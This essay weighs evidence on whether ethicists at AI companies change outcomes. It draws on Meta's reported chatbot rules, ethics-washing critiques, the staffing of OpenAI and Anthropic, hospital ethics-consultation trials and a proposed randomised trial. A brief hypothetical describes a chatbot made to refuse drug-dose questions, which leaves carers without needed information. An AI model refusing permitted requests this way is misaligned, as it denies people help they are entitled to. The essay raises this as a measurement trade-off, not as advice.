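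An article from the University of Dundee argues that philosophy is useful to AI companies because a company can check whether its model has absorbed a principle and retrain it if not, which nobody can do with a person. The argument is good but limited, because these tests measure only how well the model learned the principle. A model could follow a badly chosen principle just as faithfully, so the tests don't show whether the philosophers chose better principles than the engineers would have.

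### Meta's chatbot rules

An ethicist's involvement does not guarantee a good result. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document said that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, "including its chief ethicist", had approved the rules.

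Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that such conversations should never have been allowed and that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out. The company did not comment on the example about race and declined to share the new version of the document. Senator Edward J. Markey's office criticised Meta for revising the rules only when the report made them public.

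Meta's process included an ethicist, who approved the rules. Reuters did not identify the person or report what they had said about the document. The ethicist may have agreed with the passage on children, or never read it among the 200 pages. They may have objected, lost the argument and approved the rest, or already persuaded colleagues to remove something worse. We don't know whether Meta would have stopped if the ethicist had refused. If Stone is right that the examples were mistakes, lawyers, policy staff and engineers missed them too.

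So the case is weak evidence about this ethicist's judgement or influence, but much better evidence about the review process. A review that included an ethicist let the passage through, and a reporter's questions led to its removal.

### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics suspect that companies hire ethicists mainly to look good. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) quotes Lisa Herzog and colleagues, who define ethics-washing as recruiting people who make ethical claims so that a company appears more ethical than it probably is, while making sure their conclusions will not significantly affect what it does. The philosopher Alice Crary made a related charge in an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*.

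Critics often cite Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru trained in engineering and computer science, so her case is evidence about how a company treated an internal critic rather than about the effect of ethics training.

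Accounts differ on how much OpenAI has involved ethicists. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* repeats a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive, that "hundreds of moral philosophers" had helped with the rules for ChatGPT. The company had only one dedicated ethicist, according to a person quoted in the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. She left in July 2026, and OpenAI did not replace her. Both accounts could be true, since a company can consult many philosophers briefly without employing them.

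OpenAI replied that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams consider it while building models. The departing ethicist had similarly argued at a conference that no one person should be an AI developer's moral centre. Spreading the responsibility makes sense because value decisions arise in many teams. However, interviews with engineers have repeatedly found that when everyone shares responsibility for harm, people assume it belongs to someone else.

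By Herzog's definition, Anthropic's constitution is hard to dismiss as ethics-washing, because the company trains its models on what the authors wrote. But influencing how Claude answers people is different from influencing which models Anthropic builds, when it releases them and who may buy them. In an essay introduced in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026), H. Mustafa Akyol argues that institutions can turn philosophers into people who carry out a framework instead of asking whether it is legitimate. The constitution's list of authors doesn't show whether they can question the company's plans. Companies could respond to this criticism by publishing cases where they took an ethicist's advice even though it lost them money or delayed their work, and cases where they rejected it.

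### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing projects that have ethicists with projects that don't can mislead, because companies don't assign ethicists at random. For example, a company might have 100 risky projects and 100 routine ones, and put an ethicist on every risky project. Suppose 40 of the risky projects would have caused serious harm without ethicists, but only 30 do with them, and five of the routine projects also cause serious harm. An outsider who saw harm from 30% of the projects with ethicists and 5% of those without might conclude that ethicists make things worse, even though they prevented serious harm in 10 projects.

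The bias can also run the other way. If teams ask for an ethicist, the most conscientious ones will probably ask first, and their products might have been safer anyway.

The effect of involving ethicists is hard to measure because the harms they prevent leave no victims to count. An ethicist who persuades a team to drop a feature in its first week may achieve more than one who writes a long report on a finished product, but only the report will be easy to find later. Companies could record which proposals teams changed or abandoned, and why, but someone would still have to guess what would have happened otherwise.

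People also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Suppose an ethicist persuades a team to make its chatbot refuse questions about drug doses. The chatbot will give fewer dangerous answers, but it will also refuse carers who need the information at night. Whether the ethicist appears to have helped then depends on whether a study counts dangerous answers or unanswered questions. Researchers can reduce this problem by announcing in advance what they will measure and including harms as well as benefits.

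### Trials of ethics consultation in hospitals

Hospitals faced the same difficulties and ran randomised trials anyway. Many have ethicists who advise when doctors, patients and families disagree about treatment. *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting* (Schneiderman et al., 2003) reports a trial of this service in seven US hospitals between 2000 and 2002. The trial included 551 intensive care patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values, such as a disagreement about whether to continue life support. The researchers offered an ethics consultation to the doctors and families of a randomly chosen group of these patients.

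About the same share of patients died in both groups. Among those who died in hospital, patients in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days there on average, including 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives who answered questions about the consultations, 87% found them helpful. The hospital records are the stronger evidence, because people can find a consultation helpful even if it changes nothing.

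Calling the change an improvement is itself a value judgment. The researchers thought the extra treatment had no benefit because the patients died anyway. A family that wanted every possible day might disagree, and nobody knew for certain in advance which patients would die. The similar death rates are some evidence that the consultations did not shorten the lives of people who would have recovered.

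A later trial found no such effect. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck et al., 2014) reports a randomized trial of 384 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days. An ethicist joined about half of the cases without waiting for a dispute. This did not significantly reduce the length of stay or the amount of treatment, possibly because many of these patients had no conflict for an ethicist to help resolve.

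AI teams may need an ethicist before anyone raises a conflict. A family that disagrees with a doctor can usually say so, but the people whose records an engineer deletes will probably never hear about it. An ethicist on an AI team may have to find the disagreement before helping to settle it, and hospital trials don't measure how well ethicists do that.

A large AI company could test whether ethicists change the outcome by randomly embedding them in some of its product teams. Before the trial, it could decide what to measure, such as error rates for minorities, harmful answers, wrongly refused requests and delays to release. Judges who did not know which teams had an ethicist could then assess the products. A third group of teams could get an extra engineer instead, to check whether any benefit came from the ethics training or just from having an extra person.

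The trial would need many teams. Suppose it had only 20, and serious flaws turned up in three of the ten products made with an ethicist and five of the ten made without one. If ethicists made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would still arise by chance about a third of the time. Anthropic could run a cheaper experiment on its constitution by asking philosophers and engineers to write separate versions, training otherwise identical models on each, and having users and outside experts compare the answers without knowing which model gave them.
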